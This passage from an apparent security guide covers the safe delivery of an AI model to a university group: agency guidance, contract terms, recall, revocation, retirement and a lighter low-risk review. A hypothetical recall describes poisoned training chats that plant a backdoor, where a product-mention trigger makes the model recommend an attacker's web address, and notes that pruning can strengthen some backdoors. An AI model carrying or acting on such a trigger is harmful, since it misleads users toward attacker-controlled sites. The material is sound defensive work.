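Packaging a model does not make its files safer. CNCF (2025) states that ModelPack treats model files as "opaque binaries", so a package can hold a pickle file as easily as a safetensors file. A layer can carry a format label, such as the GGUF label that Docker lists in its software, but whoever packs the model chooses the label. An admission rule that permits only safetensors should therefore examine the file itself.

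An ordinary folder with a signed manifest is enough for one delivery to one university. Packaging is more useful to an organization that already has a container registry and handles many models.

### What agencies in eight countries advise

In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre reissued its guidance on AI supply chains jointly with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Much of their advice matches the procedure above:

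| Subject | What the agencies advise |
|---|---|
| Secure formats | Use formats that cannot run code, and safe loading settings, wherever possible |
| Verified versions | Keep a registry of specific versions, and verify and test each new one before approving it |
| Bills of materials | Require and maintain inventories of AI components and software, or equivalent documents |
| Quarantine | Keep outside data on isolated systems and test it before bringing it inside |
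| Supplier terms | Put security requirements in contracts, agree who is responsible for what, and make sure that suppliers report incidents when they discover them |

The quarantine advice is about datasets. For models, the clearer source is NSA's guidance from 2024.

Some of the advice is too optimistic. The agencies suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use to disrupt hidden malware and some poisoning. This can work against malware, but in experiments by Hughes and colleagues, some backdoors became stronger after pruning. The agencies also suggest that users rebuild a model from its components and compare checksums, but ordinary training does not allow this.

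None of this guidance is binding. The agencies write "should" throughout and leave each organization to set priorities based on its own risk assessment. A companion document, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), warns readers not to treat the material as legal advice.

ETSI's standard sounds stricter because it uses "shall". It requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share and to notify operators of security updates, and it requires organizations to repeat evaluations on any released model they plan to use. But the standard is not a law, and its Estonian catalog entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it. ETSI also did not design the standard for academics who build and test AI systems only for research. The group would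 lose that exemption if it offered the model to students as a service.

The law can still impose binding duties. ETSI notes that a developer can be a "provider" under the EU's AI Act when it places a system on the market or puts it into service. An organization that deploys a system can be a "deployer", and can become a provider by changing the system. The group might therefore take on new duties by fine-tuning the company's model and putting the result into service. Data protection law may also apply, because the weights could reveal what customers wrote. Whether these laws cover a private research delivery depends on the country and the use, so the company and the university should get legal advice before the company sends anything.

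### Terms to agree before delivery

A contract can turn the agencies' advice into an obligation between the two organizations. It should settle at least these points:

- The company names its signing key and the people who may approve a release. Both sides name an incident contact and a deputy.
- Each side reports a suspected flaw or break-in within a fixed time, such as one day, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.
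- The group may or may not modify the model and pass on the results. If it may, it keeps a list of every derived model and recipient.
- The company keeps its training data and records long enough to investigate a flaw, and helps the group respond to one. ETSI recommends agreeing on incident support in contracts with users.
- Both sides know when the group must delete the weights, what happens to derived models and which records survive.

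The one-day limit is only an example. A short deadline is practical if the first notice can be incomplete, but a company that has to identify the cause before giving notice could take weeks.

### A recall with two derived models

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* advises organizations to list their AI assets and set up response teams before an incident. The hypothetical case below shows why the list matters.

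In March, the company discovers that an intruder used the password for its "trainer" account to add poisoned examples to the support chats. When a prompt mentions a certain product, the model recommends a web address the intruder controls. By the time of the discovery, the group has fine-tuned the model to classify errors and compressed the fine-tuned version to run on laptops.

The company sends the group a recall notice with the affected manifest hash, the reason for the recall, the known effects and an instruction to stop using the model. The group verifies the notice by calling its contact at the company on a number it already has, because an attacker could use a false notice to deliver a malicious "replacement".

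**Tracing.** The group searches its lineage records for models whose parent has the affected hash, then searches again for the children of whatever it finds:

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Models with parent `5a1e…` (the company's model) | `error-model`, hash `8b20…` |
| Models with parent `8b20…` | `error-model-small`, hash `d47c…` |
| Models with parent `d47c…` | None |

A single search would have missed the laptop version. Lineage records also miss other uses of the model, so the group has to ask whether anyone used its answers as training data, copied its code into a program or relied on it for a published result.

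**Revocation.** The company's signature on the flawed model and the group's approval signature both remain valid, so the administrator removes all three hashes from the approved list and makes sure the admission rule checks this list as well as the signatures. The rule only applies when a job starts, so the administrator also has to stop jobs that are already running. Laptop users have to delete their copies by hand. If the group has given a derived model to anyone else, it has to issue its own recall notice.

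The group can test both derived models with the trigger, which is much easier than searching for an unknown one. A bad answer confirms that a model is affected, but normal answers don't prove it is safe, because fine-tuning may have changed the trigger or made the backdoor less reliable. Whatever the results, the group should withdraw both models and keep one encrypted copy of each for the investigation.

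**Credentials.** The company closes the "trainer" account and replaces every password, access token and key that the account could read. If these include the signing key, the group must stop accepting the old public key and confirm the new one by phone. A signature made with a bare key has no trustworthy date, so the thief could sign a file and claim it dates from January. The group can check its own record of when it received each hash to see which deliveries came before the theft.

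The group kept all credentials out of the sandbox, so it has few to replace. If someone had connected the model to a mailbox in the meantime, the group would have to replace the mailbox login and review the messages sent from that account.

**Replacement.** The NSA advises organizations to be ready to return quickly to the "last known good state". For the group, this could be the public base model or an earlier release that the company trained before the intrusion. The company should remove the poisoned examples and fine-tune the clean base model again, since training the flawed model further might leave the backdoor in place. The new model has a new hash and goes through all nine steps.

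The group then repeats its own fine-tuning and compression. If it kept the data, code and settings, this mostly takes computing time. It should verify the new model's signature again before fine-tuning it, as Google recommends for any model that is used in another training run.

A short drill before any incident would show whether this works. The administrator picks a hash at random and measures how long it takes to find every derived model, running job and recipient. The two organizations could also adapt the sample playbooks in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), one of which is for detecting poisoned training data.

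### Retiring the model

When the project ends, the administrator removes the model from the approved list, stops its jobs, cancels the group's access to the company's repository, and deletes the weights, including backups. The group leader confirms this to the company in writing.

Derived models need a separate decision because a fine-tuned or compressed version still contains most of what the company shared. The group should keep the hashes, decisions and lineage records after deleting the weights. These records take up little space, and the company may years later discover a flaw that affected a published result.

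### Costs and a lighter procedure

The full procedure would be a heavy burden on a small research group. If it took three days to set up and one day for each model, a group that tries 40 models a year would spend 43 days on it, about a fifth of one person's working year. These figures are assumptions, but they suggest that many groups would skip the procedure if it applied to every model.

The official guidance leaves room for a lighter review. NSA wrote its advice mainly for organizations in "high-threat, high-value environments", and ETSI lets operators consider cost when they choose controls. If 35 of the 40 models were low-risk and took an hour each, the total review time would fall to about 12 days a year.

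A model should count as low-risk only if all of these are true:

- Its weights are in safetensors, and an installed library supports its architecture without extra code.
- It has no tools and receives no confidential data.
- A person checks its answers before anyone acts on them.
- The group will not publish the model, models derived from it, or results that depend on its answers being honest.

For such a model, one researcher downloads a fixed commit, records the hashes, checks the signature if there is one, confirms that the download contains no pickle or Python files, and reads the settings and chat template. The researcher then runs the model in a container without a network connection. The group skips the backdoor tests, the training record and the second reviewer. A read-only folder and a text file of approved hashes are enough, so the group doesn't need Kubernetes or a container registry.

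The group accepts that a backdoor could go unnoticed and that the person checking the answers might miss a false one. It also accepts a small chance that a flaw in the loading library lets a malicious file escape the container. If a researcher later wants to connect the model to email or use it to label data for a paper, the model no longer qualifies as low-risk and must go through the full procedure first.
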